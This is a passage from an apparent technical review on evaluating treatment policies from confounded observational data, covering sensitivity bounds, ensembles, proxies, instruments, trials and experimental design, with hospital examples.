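To get a narrower interval, an analyst can assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced the doctors. The usual way to do this is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced. It compares the odds of a treatment given the hidden factor $u$ with the odds seen in the data, and assumes that they differ by at most a factor of Λ:

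$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,[1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u)]}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,[1-\pi_b(a\mid s)]} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

If Λ is 1, the doctors' choice doesn't depend on anything hidden. In the example, doctors choose A half the time, so the odds of A in the data are 1. With Λ = 2, the odds for any type of patient must be between 1/2 and 2, so doctors give A to between a third and two thirds of each type.

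To turn this limit into an interval, one has to reweight the patients who received A so that they represent everyone. A type of patient that doctors rarely chose for A is scarce in that group, so each such patient has to count for more. The correct weight is $P(A)/P(A\mid u)$. With Λ = 2 it can be as low as $0.5/(2/3)=0.75$ and as high as $0.5/(1/3)=1.5$. For other values,

$$P(A)+\frac{1-P(A)}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \text{weight} \;\le\; P(A)+\Lambda\,[1-P(A)]$$

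The weights must also average 1 among the patients who received A. In the worst case for A, every success has the lowest weight, so the success rate is $0.6\times0.75=0.45$. Each failure then has a weight of 1.375, which is within the limit. In the best case, every failure has the lowest weight, and the success rate is $1-0.4\times0.75=0.70$.

| Λ | Share of any type that doctors give A | Interval for A | Interval for B |
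|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 44% to 56% | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 9 | 10% to 90% | 0.333 to 0.778 | 0.278 to 0.722 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The intervals for A and B meet at Λ = 1.25, which is a very small amount of confounding. In the world where they meet, half the patients have a good prognosis and recover on either treatment, while the others recover 10% of the time on either. Doctors give A to 56% of the patients with a good prognosis and to 44% of the rest. The recorded success rates are then 60% for A and 50% for B, although each treatment would succeed in 55% of patients if everyone received it.

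This world also shows why the intervals are so wide. The model limits how much the hidden factor affects the choice of treatment, but not how much it affects the outcome, so in the extreme worlds the factor almost determines who recovers. A clinician who finds that implausible would need a model that also limits the effect on outcomes.

### Λ is not Γ

Papers in this field measure confounding in three ways and often use the same letter for them. Pace and colleagues' Γ is a ratio of probabilities for two types of patient. Λ is a ratio of odds, and compares each type of patient with the average in the data. An older model by Paul Rosenbaum, which Namkoong and colleagues extend, compares the odds for two types of patient.

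The table applies all three to World 2 and to the earlier example in which a fifth of patients were diabetic and doctors gave A to 10% of them and to 90% of the rest.

| Measure | World 2 | Diabetes example |
|---|---|---|
| Γ (ratio of probabilities) | 9 | 9 |
| Λ (odds compared with the average) | 9 | 26 |
| Rosenbaum's odds ratio | 81 | 81 |

Λ is larger in the diabetes example because diabetic patients are a minority, so the average odds are close to the other patients' odds and far from the diabetic patients' odds. A limit of 9 therefore allows World 2 on two of the measures and rules it out on the third. Readers comparing limits from different papers have to check how each paper defines the measure.

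### Which treatment the bounds favour

A worst-case rule picks the treatment whose interval has the highest lower end. In the two-world example, this is A for every value of Λ. The lower end is 0.45 for A and 0.375 for B at Λ = 2, and 0.333 for A and 0.278 for B at Λ = 9. A penalty on the variance across Worlds 1 and 2 picks B once $\lambda$ exceeds 10.

The two rules disagree because the bounds also allow worlds in which the record makes B look better than it is, such as World 3 once Λ is large enough. Doctors used the two treatments equally often, so the same limits on the weights apply to both, and the treatment with the better record still ranks higher.

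If World 2 is true, A is the wrong choice, because it succeeds in 40% of patients and B succeeds in 50%. The lower bound on A's success rate at Λ = 9 is still correct, since 40% is above 33.3%. The bound of 45% at Λ = 2 is wrong, because World 2 breaks the assumed limit.

A worst-case rule also favours whatever doctors did most often. Suppose the recorded success rates are unchanged but only 20% of patients received A. At Λ = 2, the interval for A is 0.36 to 0.76 and the interval for B is 0.45 to 0.55, so the rule now picks B. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) instead minimizes the largest possible loss compared with the best treatment. That loss is $0.55-0.36=0.19$ for A and $0.76-0.45=0.31$ for B, so this criterion picks A. Analysts who agree on the intervals still have to decide whether they more want to avoid a low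 success rate or a large loss compared with the best treatment.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) measures the loss against a baseline, usually current practice, and looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement. If the baseline is to give everyone B, the method switches to A only when A's lowest value exceeds B's highest, which requires Λ below 1.25. If the baseline is A, it stays with A. Kallus and Zhou prove that if the true weights are within the assumed limits, the learned policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the number of patients grows.

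Their main example shows why a hospital might want this guarantee. Observational data from the Women's Health Initiative suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. In the parallel randomized trial, researchers stopped the treatment early because it increased the risk of the disease. Kallus and Zhou built a partly simulated test from the two datasets, training policies on the observational data and evaluating them on the trial data. Policies that ignored hidden confounding did harm, while those learned with their method could improve on the baseline.

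The worst case for a single decision remains easy to compute even with many kinds of patient. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) explains that the method of Kallus and Zhou needs only a one-dimensional search for a cutoff. Patients on one side of the cutoff get the highest allowed weight, and patients on the other side get the lowest. Newer work also aims for *sharp* bounds, which are as narrow as the data and the assumption permit. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a formula for sharp bounds and reports a treatment recommendation that stayed the same for every Λ tried between 1.5 and 4.

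In *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021), Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues bound treatment effects for individuals. Like Pace and colleagues, they separate doubt about confounding from the two usual kinds of uncertainty, but they set an explicit limit on the hidden factor's influence instead of using a distribution over worlds.

### When every decision is confounded

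Confounding can do much more damage over a series of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment has no effect and half the patients will recover whatever happens. If doctors choose action 1 at each step two thirds of the time for patients who will recover and one third of the time for the others, then 67% of patients who received action 1 once will recover. Among those who received it five times in a row, 97% will. Always choosing action 1 therefore seems to save almost everyone, and always choosing the other action almost no one.

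The width of the bounds therefore depends heavily on how the hidden factor behaves over time. The next table uses the 13-block version of the two-world example, in which each success earns 1 point and always giving A appears, from the record, to be worth 7.8 points.

| Assumption about the hidden factor | Value of always giving A |
|---|---|
| Drawn afresh in each block, Λ = 2 | 5.9 to 9.1 |
| Drawn afresh in each block, no limit | 3.9 to 10.4 |
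| May persist from block to block, Λ = 2 | 1.8 to 11.8 |
| May persist from block to block, no limit | 0.6 to 12.6 |

(The third row bounds each block separately, so the exact interval may be a little narrower.)

If the factor can persist from one block to the next, a limit of Λ = 2 barely narrows the interval, because the weights multiply across blocks. After 13 blocks, one patient's record could be weighted by as little as $0.75^{13}\approx0.02$ or as much as $1.5^{13}\approx195$. Assuming that the factor is drawn afresh in each block narrows the interval far more than the limit does.

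Namkoong and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that only one known decision is confounded. In their sepsis example, that decision is whether to give antibiotics on arrival, after which the team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. They tested their bounds in a simulator where antibiotics did help. The bounds still ranked the policy with antibiotics higher for odds ratios of up to 5.6 on Rosenbaum's measure, which in their setup means doctors treat about 70% of one type of patient and 30% of the other. A simpler bound failed at 1.75, where doctors treat about 57% and 43%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the bounds stop being informative at around 1.5 if every decision is confounded.

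Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, let the hidden factor affect every decision. It can be fixed for each person or redrawn at each step, but earlier treatment must not influence it. They work with the share of time a policy spends in each state over the long run, instead of multiplying weights along a patient's history. The resulting interval is sharp and doesn't widen with the number of steps. However, the calculation is difficult, and they demonstrated it only on very small problems, such as a three-by-three grid with a hidden wind.

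Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, extend the idea to large problems and to learning a policy. They assume that the hidden factor is *memoryless*, which means that once the current recorded state is known, the past contains no further information about the factor. Their method works backwards from the last decision, like ordinary value learning, but replaces each average with a more pessimistic one:

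$$Q(s,a)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid s,a,\ Y\text{ in its lowest } \tfrac{1}{1+\Lambda}\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the reward plus the value of the next state, and $\alpha$ is the lowest allowed weight. For A at Λ = 2, $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the lowest third of outcomes are all failures, so the result is $0.75\times0.6+0.25\times0=0.45$, as before. The bounds are sharp for two actions. With more than two, the worst cases for different actions may not be able to occur in the same world, so the bounds remain valid but can be too wide.

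In a simple linear model, Bruns-Smith and Zhou find that the loss in value from this caution grows at most with the logarithm of Λ. It grows linearly with the number of decisions if changes in the patient's state fade over time, but can grow exponentially if they build up. They also find that large values of Λ make the bounds harder to estimate, because the second average then uses fewer cases, only a sixteenth of them at Λ = 15.

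The method was tested in a simulation where a moderate treatment is best on average but an aggressive one looks better in the records. Always giving the moderate treatment earns 0. Ordinary value learning earned −2.34, and the robust method earned −2.01 at Λ = 2 and −1.82 at Λ = 4. Adding the previous state to the patient's description raised the last figure to −1.57. The true Λ was only about 2, so the method did better with a limit about twice as large as necessary. The hidden factor tended to persist, which violates the method's assumption. The method still did better than ordinary value learning, but much worse than always giving the moderate treatment.

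Li and colleagues use no limit on confounding at all in their work on Atari games. For each action, their program computes

$$Q(s,a)=P(a\mid s)\,\big[\text{usual target}\big]+\big[1-P(a\mid s)\big]\,\big[r_{\min}+\gamma\min_{s'}\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

Whenever the expert chose a different action from the one being evaluated, the program assumes that the evaluated action would have earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst next state. This is Manski's lower bound applied at every step, with a hidden factor drawn afresh each time. In the two-world example, it gives A a value of 0.30. The bound is tight where the expert nearly always takes the same action, and it discourages actions that the expert rarely takes. This may partly explain why such a pessimistic rule worked so well with skilled demonstrators. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* uses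 a similar equation to create extra rewards that guide a program when it later practises on its own.

### Choosing the limit

The data can't reveal Λ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* calls the choice of Λ "an important yet unresolved issue", and Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who made the decisions. To help choose Λ, analysts often leave out one recorded variable at a time and see how much the predicted odds of treatment change. Bruns-Smith and Zhou imagine a study in which smoking status is the strongest recorded influence on treatment and changes the odds by a factor of 3. Someone who believes that no hidden factor influences treatment more than smoking could then set Λ to 3.

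When they did this with intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, the 90th percentile of the changes in odds was 1.42 and the 99th was 2.48. Both are above 1.25, so neither limit would settle the choice between A and B in the two-world example. The comparison was also hard to interpret because preprocessing had turned the measurements into abstract features. A doctor can judge whether anything unrecorded matters more than a known factor like smoking, but can't make that judgment about an abstract feature.

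The data provide more evidence about whether the factor is memoryless, since a persistent one normally leaves correlations between earlier and later steps. Bruns-Smith and Zhou found such correlations in MIMIC-III going back two steps, so they added two earlier states to each patient's description. Adding a third could have reduced the prediction error by at most 2.4%. Checking for these correlations can miss a persistent factor if its effects cancel out exactly, which their proof assumes doesn't happen.

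Some hidden factors clearly violate the assumption. Bruns-Smith and Zhou mention socioeconomic status, which persists and which medical records reflect poorly, and they advise against using their method when such a factor is the main concern. Diabetes in the sepsis simulator of Pace and colleagues likely violates it too, since it lasts for the whole stay. The ensemble is designed for persistent hidden factors like these.

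*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an evaluation when the range of possible values is narrow and collecting more informative data when it is wide. But a narrow range is only as trustworthy as the limit Λ used to compute it. For example, at Λ = 1 the range for A is the single value 0.60, even if World 2 is true.

### Bounds or an ensemble

Pace and colleagues object that bounds from sensitivity analysis remain wide and are often poorly suited to problems with many variables or many decisions. The 13-block table supports this. A hospital can't do much with a policy value that lies anywhere between 1.8 and 11.8, whereas an ensemble gives each action a single penalty, which lets the hospital rank the actions. In the simulated ward, the variance penalty also earned far more than the worst-world rule, though that rule did not use a calculated bound.

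The width of a correct interval shows how little the records and the stated assumption determine, so it is not a defect of the method. An ensemble gives a more definite answer to the same question by adding assumptions in the prior on the context, the number of context dimensions and the training weights, where a clinician can't easily examine them. The spread of an ensemble is also not guaranteed to cover the true value. With a sensitivity bound, anyone can see what the result depends on and vary Λ to find where the conclusion changes.

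The two approaches can also lead to different treatment. As Bruns-Smith and Zhou raised Λ on the MIMIC-III records, their policies moved from fluids alone towards vasopressors, which they consider consistent with clinical studies. In very ill patients, the policy of Pace and colleagues tended to use less of both than doctors did. The two studies differed in hospitals, rewards and sets of actions, so this is not a direct comparison, but it shows that caution alone does not determine the treatment.

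Pace and colleagues suggest combining the methods by keeping only the worlds that satisfy a sensitivity limit, but in their own test this sharply lowered the return. We think it makes more sense to use an ensemble to find a policy when the problem is too large for exact bounds, and then to check that policy with a sensitivity analysis. The check finds the Λ at which the policy's lowest value drops below what the doctors achieved. In the two-world example, the doctors succeeded with 55% of patients. Always giving A passes this check only up to Λ = 1.25, and always giving B, which the variance penalty can select, fails even at Λ = 1.

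## Which new data would reduce the uncertainty

The only reason delphic uncertainty does not shrink as a hospital adds records is that the same doctors keep choosing treatments in the same way. Other kinds of data can reduce it, sometimes with very few patients.

### A coin that the data never touch

Young shows this with a simpler version of the earlier coin example, in which all the data come from one place and the task is to predict an outcome in another. Outcomes in the first place are still independent of the hidden coin $J$, but every outcome in the second now equals $J$, instead of matching it 90% of the time.

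The best prediction is still even odds after a million observations from the first place, but one observation from the second place reveals $J$ and removes all the uncertainty.

The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is *mutual information*, which here is the average amount by which learning $J$ would reduce the uncertainty about the outcome. It equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69, at every sample size. The aleatoric uncertainty is zero because $J$ determines the outcome.

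This is why Young splits epistemic uncertainty into a *sample-reducible* part, which more of the same data removes, and a *mechanism-reducible* part, which only data from a different source can remove. The third class, aleatoric uncertainty, remains even for someone who knows $J$.

The example also shows that the field's usual measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its usual definition, which is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. By that measure, all the uncertainty about the coin is epistemic and the aleatoric part is zero. But more training data would remove none of this uncertainty, so under the definition all of it would have to be aleatoric.

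Few researchers would defend that definition literally. Most would probably say that some kind of data could, in principle, reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young replies that reducibility then depends on which data one can collect, and that working systems still rely on the literal definition. Many of these systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data, and researchers often validate an estimator by showing that its output falls as the dataset grows.

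### A third kind of uncertainty, or part of the second

Pace and colleagues count delphic uncertainty as a third kind, separate from aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In Young's scheme it is epistemic and mechanism-reducible. The difference is only in terminology, because Pace and colleagues use "epistemic" in its narrow sense.

Young's class is also wider than delphic uncertainty, since it includes the coin example, which has no confounder, only a place that nobody sampled. The hospital has plenty of patients on treatment A but no data from a different way of deciding who receives A. "Mechanism-reducible" is the more useful term for someone deciding what to do next, because it points to the remedy, while "delphic" describes the cause of the doubt. A single figure for epistemic uncertainty does not show whether to collect more of the same data or a different kind.

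Running a policy on enough patients would reveal its value, so delphic uncertainty about that value can always be reduced in principle. A hospital that is not allowed to run the policy may still be unable to reduce it.

Some things that data cannot identify don't affect predictions. Suppose a small network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the data show that the product of the weights is 6. The weights could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, and no amount of data would settle which, because every pair with that product gives the same prediction for every input. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) proves that uncertainty about a network's weights can persist with unlimited data while the variance of its predictions falls to zero. Rügamer counts this uncertainty about the weights as epistemic, but it can't affect a treatment decision.

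World 2 has a harmless ambiguity of the same kind. Swapping the names of the responsive and resistant types changes the parameters but not the value of any treatment.

### Randomized trials

In a trial, chance decides who receives A, so the hidden factor doesn't influence the treatment. In World 2, half the patients on A are then responsive, as in the whole population. The success rate among all patients on A is the rate the hospital would see if everyone received A, which is 60% in World 1 and 40% in World 2. The trial works even if nobody knows what the hidden factor is or whether there is one.

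Suppose chance assigns A to $k$ patients, and an analyst who started with even odds picks the more probable world. A calculation by Young for the coin example with noise fits this case exactly. The probability of picking the wrong world is at most

$$\tfrac12\,\rho^{k},\qquad \rho = 2\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}\approx0.980$$

where $\rho$ measures how much the two worlds' predictions for one patient overlap. For an ordinary record the predictions are identical, so $\rho$ is 1 and the bound stays at one half forever. With 100 patients on A in a trial, it is about 6.5%, and with 200 it is about 0.8%. The bound is generous, since the actual probabilities are about 2% and 0.2%.

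These figures assume that only two worlds are possible. If A's success rate could be anything, 100 patients would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Detecting a true 10-point difference between A and B takes about 385 patients on each treatment, by the usual standards of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection.

A hospital can also randomize a small share of its decisions. Young shows that if only a fraction $\eta$ of the data come from the informative place, the doubt still disappears, but the number of observations needed grows like $1/\eta$. If one in every hundred patients on A was assigned to it at random, and the records mark those patients, 20,000 patients on A include 200 useful ones.

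If a hospital tests a long treatment by flipping a coin between A and B in each of 13 blocks, on average only one patient in 8,192 will receive A throughout. A hospital that wants to learn the value of always giving A would do better to randomly assign each patient to a whole policy, such as A in every block.

### Recording what the doctors saw

If doctors in World 2 start recording whether each patient is responsive, the analyst can calculate A's success rate within each type and average the two rates, weighted by how common each type is. This gives the correct 40% without an experiment.

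Recording each patient's type is less efficient than running a trial, because doctors rarely give A to resistant patients. Only one patient in twenty is both resistant and given A, and the estimate depends heavily on those few. About 340 patients with a recorded type give the same precision as 100 patients on A in a trial. If doctors never gave A to resistant patients, recording the type would not help.

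Recording the patient's type can also make a better policy possible. A program can then give A to responsive patients and B to resistant ones, which succeeds in 57.5% of patients in World 2. The doctors succeed in 55%, and any policy that ignores the type succeeds in at most 50%.

The doctor's note has to include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors base the choice on two such signs but record only one, the other still confounds the comparison.

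### Proxies

When nobody can record the hidden factor itself, two suitable proxies for it can be enough. *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026) traces the idea to negative controls, which biologists and epidemiologists have long used to detect hidden influences.

Suppose that in World 2, a blood test before treatment is positive in 80% of responsive patients and 30% of resistant ones. A nurse also marks some patients as "looks well", 80% of the responsive ones and 20% of the resistant ones. Nobody records the type. Among the patients who received A, the data would then look like this:

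| Patients on A | Test positive | A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "looks well" | 78.6% | 63.6% |
| Not marked | 64.6% | 49.6% |

In both rows, the success rate is 15 points below the share of positive tests. The two figures rise and fall together because both depend on how many patients in the group are responsive. In the whole hospital, 55% of patients test positive, so A would succeed in 40% of all patients if everyone received it. In World 1, by contrast, A succeeds in 60% of patients, whether or not they have the mark.

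*Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) gives the general form. The analyst looks for a *bridge function* $h$ of the blood test $W$ that matches the average outcome $Y$ at every value of the nurse's mark $Z$, and then averages it over all patients:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y-h(W)\mid A,Z\big]=0,\qquad P(\text{success if everyone receives A})=\mathbb{E}[h(W)]$$

Here $h$ is 0.85 for a positive test and −0.15 for a negative one, and $0.55\times0.85-0.45\times0.15=0.40$. (The values of $h$ don't have to be probabilities.)

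The method depends on assumptions about the proxies. Among patients of the same type, the nurse's mark must not affect recovery, and neither the mark nor the treatment may affect the blood test. *Efficient estimation of average treatment effects with unmeasured confounding and proxies* (2025) suggests using timing to satisfy these conditions. For example, a measurement of the outcome taken before treatment can replace the blood test, because later events cannot affect it.

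Weak proxies make the answer unstable. If the nurse marked 55% of responsive patients and 45% of resistant ones, the shares of positive tests in the two rows would differ by less than two points, and a small sampling error could greatly change the result. A yes-or-no mark also can't distinguish three types of patient. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) concludes that when the proxies vary too little compared with the hidden factor, it may only be possible to find a range for the effect.

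Even good proxies do not identify everything. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) points out that the bridge function gives the treatment's effect but generally not how common each type is or how each type responds. Many compatible worlds can therefore remain, but A's success rate is the same in all of them, so its delphic variance is zero.

Proxies may also have affected the sepsis simulation of Pace and colleagues, in which diabetes is the hidden factor. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) used the same underlying simulator and found that blood glucose is an easy proxy for diabetes, since diabetes directly determines its distribution. To make the problem harder, Kausik, Lu and colleagues hid glucose while identifying patients' types. Pace and colleagues left glucose in the record, so their confounder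 may have been less hidden than "nonidentifiable" in their title suggests.

### Instruments and other hospitals

An *instrument* is something that changes which treatment patients receive, has no other effect on the outcome, and is unrelated to the hidden factor. Suppose B runs short on some days for reasons unrelated to the patients, and doctors then give A to 90% of patients instead of 50%. In World 1, A still succeeds in 60% of the patients who receive it. In World 2, doctors have to give A to more resistant patients, and if they give it to all the responsive patients and 80% of the resistant ones, its recorded success rate falls to 43%.

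The shortage days also narrow Manski's bounds, because only one patient in ten goes without A on those days. In World 2, the bounds for A are 0.385 to 0.485, which rule out World 1 without any assumption about types of patient. But if the shortages also delay other care, the comparison is invalid.

Data from a second hospital can serve the same purpose if its doctors have different habits. Suppose they give A to 70% of responsive patients and 30% of resistant ones. World 2 then predicts that A succeeds in 50% of the patients who receive it, while World 1 still predicts 60%. This works only if the patients and the effects of treatment are alike in both hospitals. Data from a third hospital, where doctors have the same habits as in the first, would not help distinguish the two worlds.

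García Meixide and Ríos Insua use differences between environments, such as hospitals, to estimate causal effects in a linear model with a hidden confounder. The confounder's contribution averages to zero within each hospital, so the average outcome depends only on the causal effects and the average measurements. To estimate the effects of ten measured quantities, the analyst needs at least ten hospitals with sufficiently different averages. The model assumes that hospitals do not differ in unmeasured ways that shift the average outcome, which may be hard to believe if one hospital treats sicker patients.

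*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* combines instruments and proxies from several datasets, each of which may be insufficient alone. The analyst draws a causal diagram and marks which parts may differ between the source hospitals and the one that will use the policy. If the diagram is right and the proxies are rich enough, the combined data identify the values in the new hospital. For one-decision problems with simple linear models, the guaranteed upper bound on the shortfall from the best policy then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the sample size. Ordinary records alone cannot provide such a guarantee for Worlds 1 and 2.

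### Longer episodes

Records from the same doctors can sometimes be enough if each patient's record is longer and the hidden factor stays fixed.

Suppose doctors in World 2 make two decisions for each patient, whose type stays the same. They give A both times to 41% of patients, compared with 25% in World 1, so a second decision per patient is enough to rule out World 1.

Observing two decisions per patient isn't enough to pin down the value of A, because another world with two types of patient produces all the same frequencies as World 2. In that world, 39% of patients always receive A, which succeeds in 66% of them, and the others receive it 18% of the time, with 40% success. If everyone received A, it would succeed in 50% of patients, compared with 40% in World 2. Observing a third decision distinguishes the two worlds, because doctors give A all three times to 36.5% of patients in World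 2 and to 39.4% in the other world.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, explain when repeated views are enough. They assume that a person belongs to one of $r$ hidden types, and that the views are independent of one another within each type. Building on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal, they show that three views identify the types, apart from their names, if

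$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2r+2$$

where $I_j$ measures how distinct the types are in view $j$. It is the largest number such that any $I_j$ types have *linearly independent* distributions, which means that none is a weighted combination of the others. In World 2, a view is one decision with its outcome. The two types have different distributions, so each $I_j$ is 2 and the condition holds exactly, with 6 on both sides.

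Two views generally do not give a unique answer. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) describes an exception for cases such as two types that each sometimes produce a result the other never does.

Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies gives some intuition for why three views help. With two types and yes-or-no views, two views give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, while three views give seven for seven. But having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues describe a model with three types and four yes-or-no views that has 15 independent frequencies for 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many settings still fit.

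More types usually require more views. With yes-or-no views, Allman and colleagues prove that $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$ views are enough for $r$ types, except in rare special cases. For 16 types, that is nine views. If every view of a person follows the same distribution, *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that $2r-1$ views are always enough, or 31 for 16 types, while $2r-2$ can fail. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) lowers the 31 to 11 if every set of four types has linearly independent distributions.

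In a real hospital stay, the patient's condition changes and earlier treatments affect later ones, so the blocks are not independent views. Kausik and colleagues therefore sort whole patient histories into groups by how the patients' states change. They estimate a new policy's value in each group and average the results, weighted by group size. They prove that the estimate becomes exact with enough data if the patient types respond differently enough, the records include the actions the new policy would take, and the histories are long enough for the starting state to stop mattering.

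Kausik and colleagues tested this with simulated sepsis stays of 60 steps. With a good method for sorting patients, their estimates were far more accurate than those of a standard method that ignored diabetes. Stays of 13 or 20 steps may be too short for the guarantee, especially since real patients recover or die.

In Pace and colleagues' work, the context is also fixed throughout a patient's stay, so some of the disagreement in their ensemble may have been ordinary epistemic uncertainty, which data from enough additional patients would have removed. Their test covered too small a range of sample sizes to rule this out.

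Longer episodes do not help if the hidden factor changes at random from one step to the next. For that case, Kausik and colleagues construct two environments that produce identical data. The same policy has a different value in each environment, and the difference grows in proportion to the length of the episode.

### Choosing the most useful experiment

A hospital that can run only a small experiment needs to know which patients would be most informative. Young derives an exact formula for how much a new observation $Z$ reduces the epistemic uncertainty about an outcome $Y_\star$:

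$$\text{value of } Z = I(J;Z)-I(J;Z\mid Y_\star)$$

Here $J$ is the unknown world and $I$ is mutual information, conditional on the data already collected. The first term measures how much $Z$ reveals about the world. The second measures how much $Z$ would still reveal about it to someone who already knew the outcome.

The second term matters because some facts about the world don't affect the answer to the question. Suppose the candidates are Worlds 1 and 3, which agree about A and disagree about B. Giving B to patients at random would soon show which world is true, but it would not improve the prediction for A. The two terms are equal, so the value is zero. A hospital choosing between A and B should therefore ask about both treatments.

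The value can even be negative. If $J$ and $Y_\star$ are independent coin tosses, learning $J$ reveals nothing about $Y_\star$. But once someone observes whether the two tosses match, learning $J$ would determine $Y_\star$. The observation raises the epistemic uncertainty from zero to $\log 2$, although predicting $Y_\star$ is no harder than before.

For the choice between Worlds 1 and 2, with even odds and the next patient's result on A as the outcome to predict, the formula gives:

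| One more patient | Information about the world | Value for predicting A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary record | 0 | 0 |
| Receives B at random | 0 | 0 |
| Receives A at random | 0.0201 | 0.0008 |
| Receives A after the doctor chose B | 0.0863 | 0.0033 |

A patient who gets A only because the experiment overrides the doctor's choice is about four times as useful as an ordinary trial patient on A. The records already show how A works in the patients to whom doctors give it, so the worlds differ only in A's success rate among the other patients, which is 60% in one world and 20% in the other. If doctors write down their choice before the experiment overrides it, 23 of these patients are enough to bring the bound on the probability of picking the wrong world below 6.5%. An ordinary trial needs 100 patients on A to do the same.

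The smaller experiment would also do less harm. If World 2 is true, it would cause about 7 more failures than ordinary care, compared with about 15 for the trial with 100 patients on A. It may still be hard to justify, because every patient would receive a treatment that the doctor advised against.

*Stable but Hidden* reaches a similar conclusion about catalysts. Its full model describes the interaction between two elements with six unknown numbers, instead of the single $c$ in the earlier example. Each measurement of a material with both elements gives one noisy equation for these numbers, so at least six measurements are needed. With $m$ well-chosen measurements, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $r$ unknowns, the average squared error is roughly proportional to $\sigma^2 r/m$. An *I-optimal design* is the set of measurements that minimizes the average error over the mixtures of interest.

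Sevi and Laulainen tested this on the same 60 pairs of elements as before, with 15 measurements for each pair. The typical error was 25% lower when they used the six unknowns that the old data could not reveal than when they used six generic features. Choosing the measurements deliberately rather than at random lowered the error by 11%. Two rules for choosing them gave nearly the same results, so identifying the six unknowns mattered more than the choice of rule.

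The hospital's records do not show how each treatment would work in patients who received the other. An analyst whose ensemble contains only Worlds 1 and 2 would test only A, because those worlds agree about B. The experiment would miss World 3, in which B would succeed in only 10% of the patients who received A.
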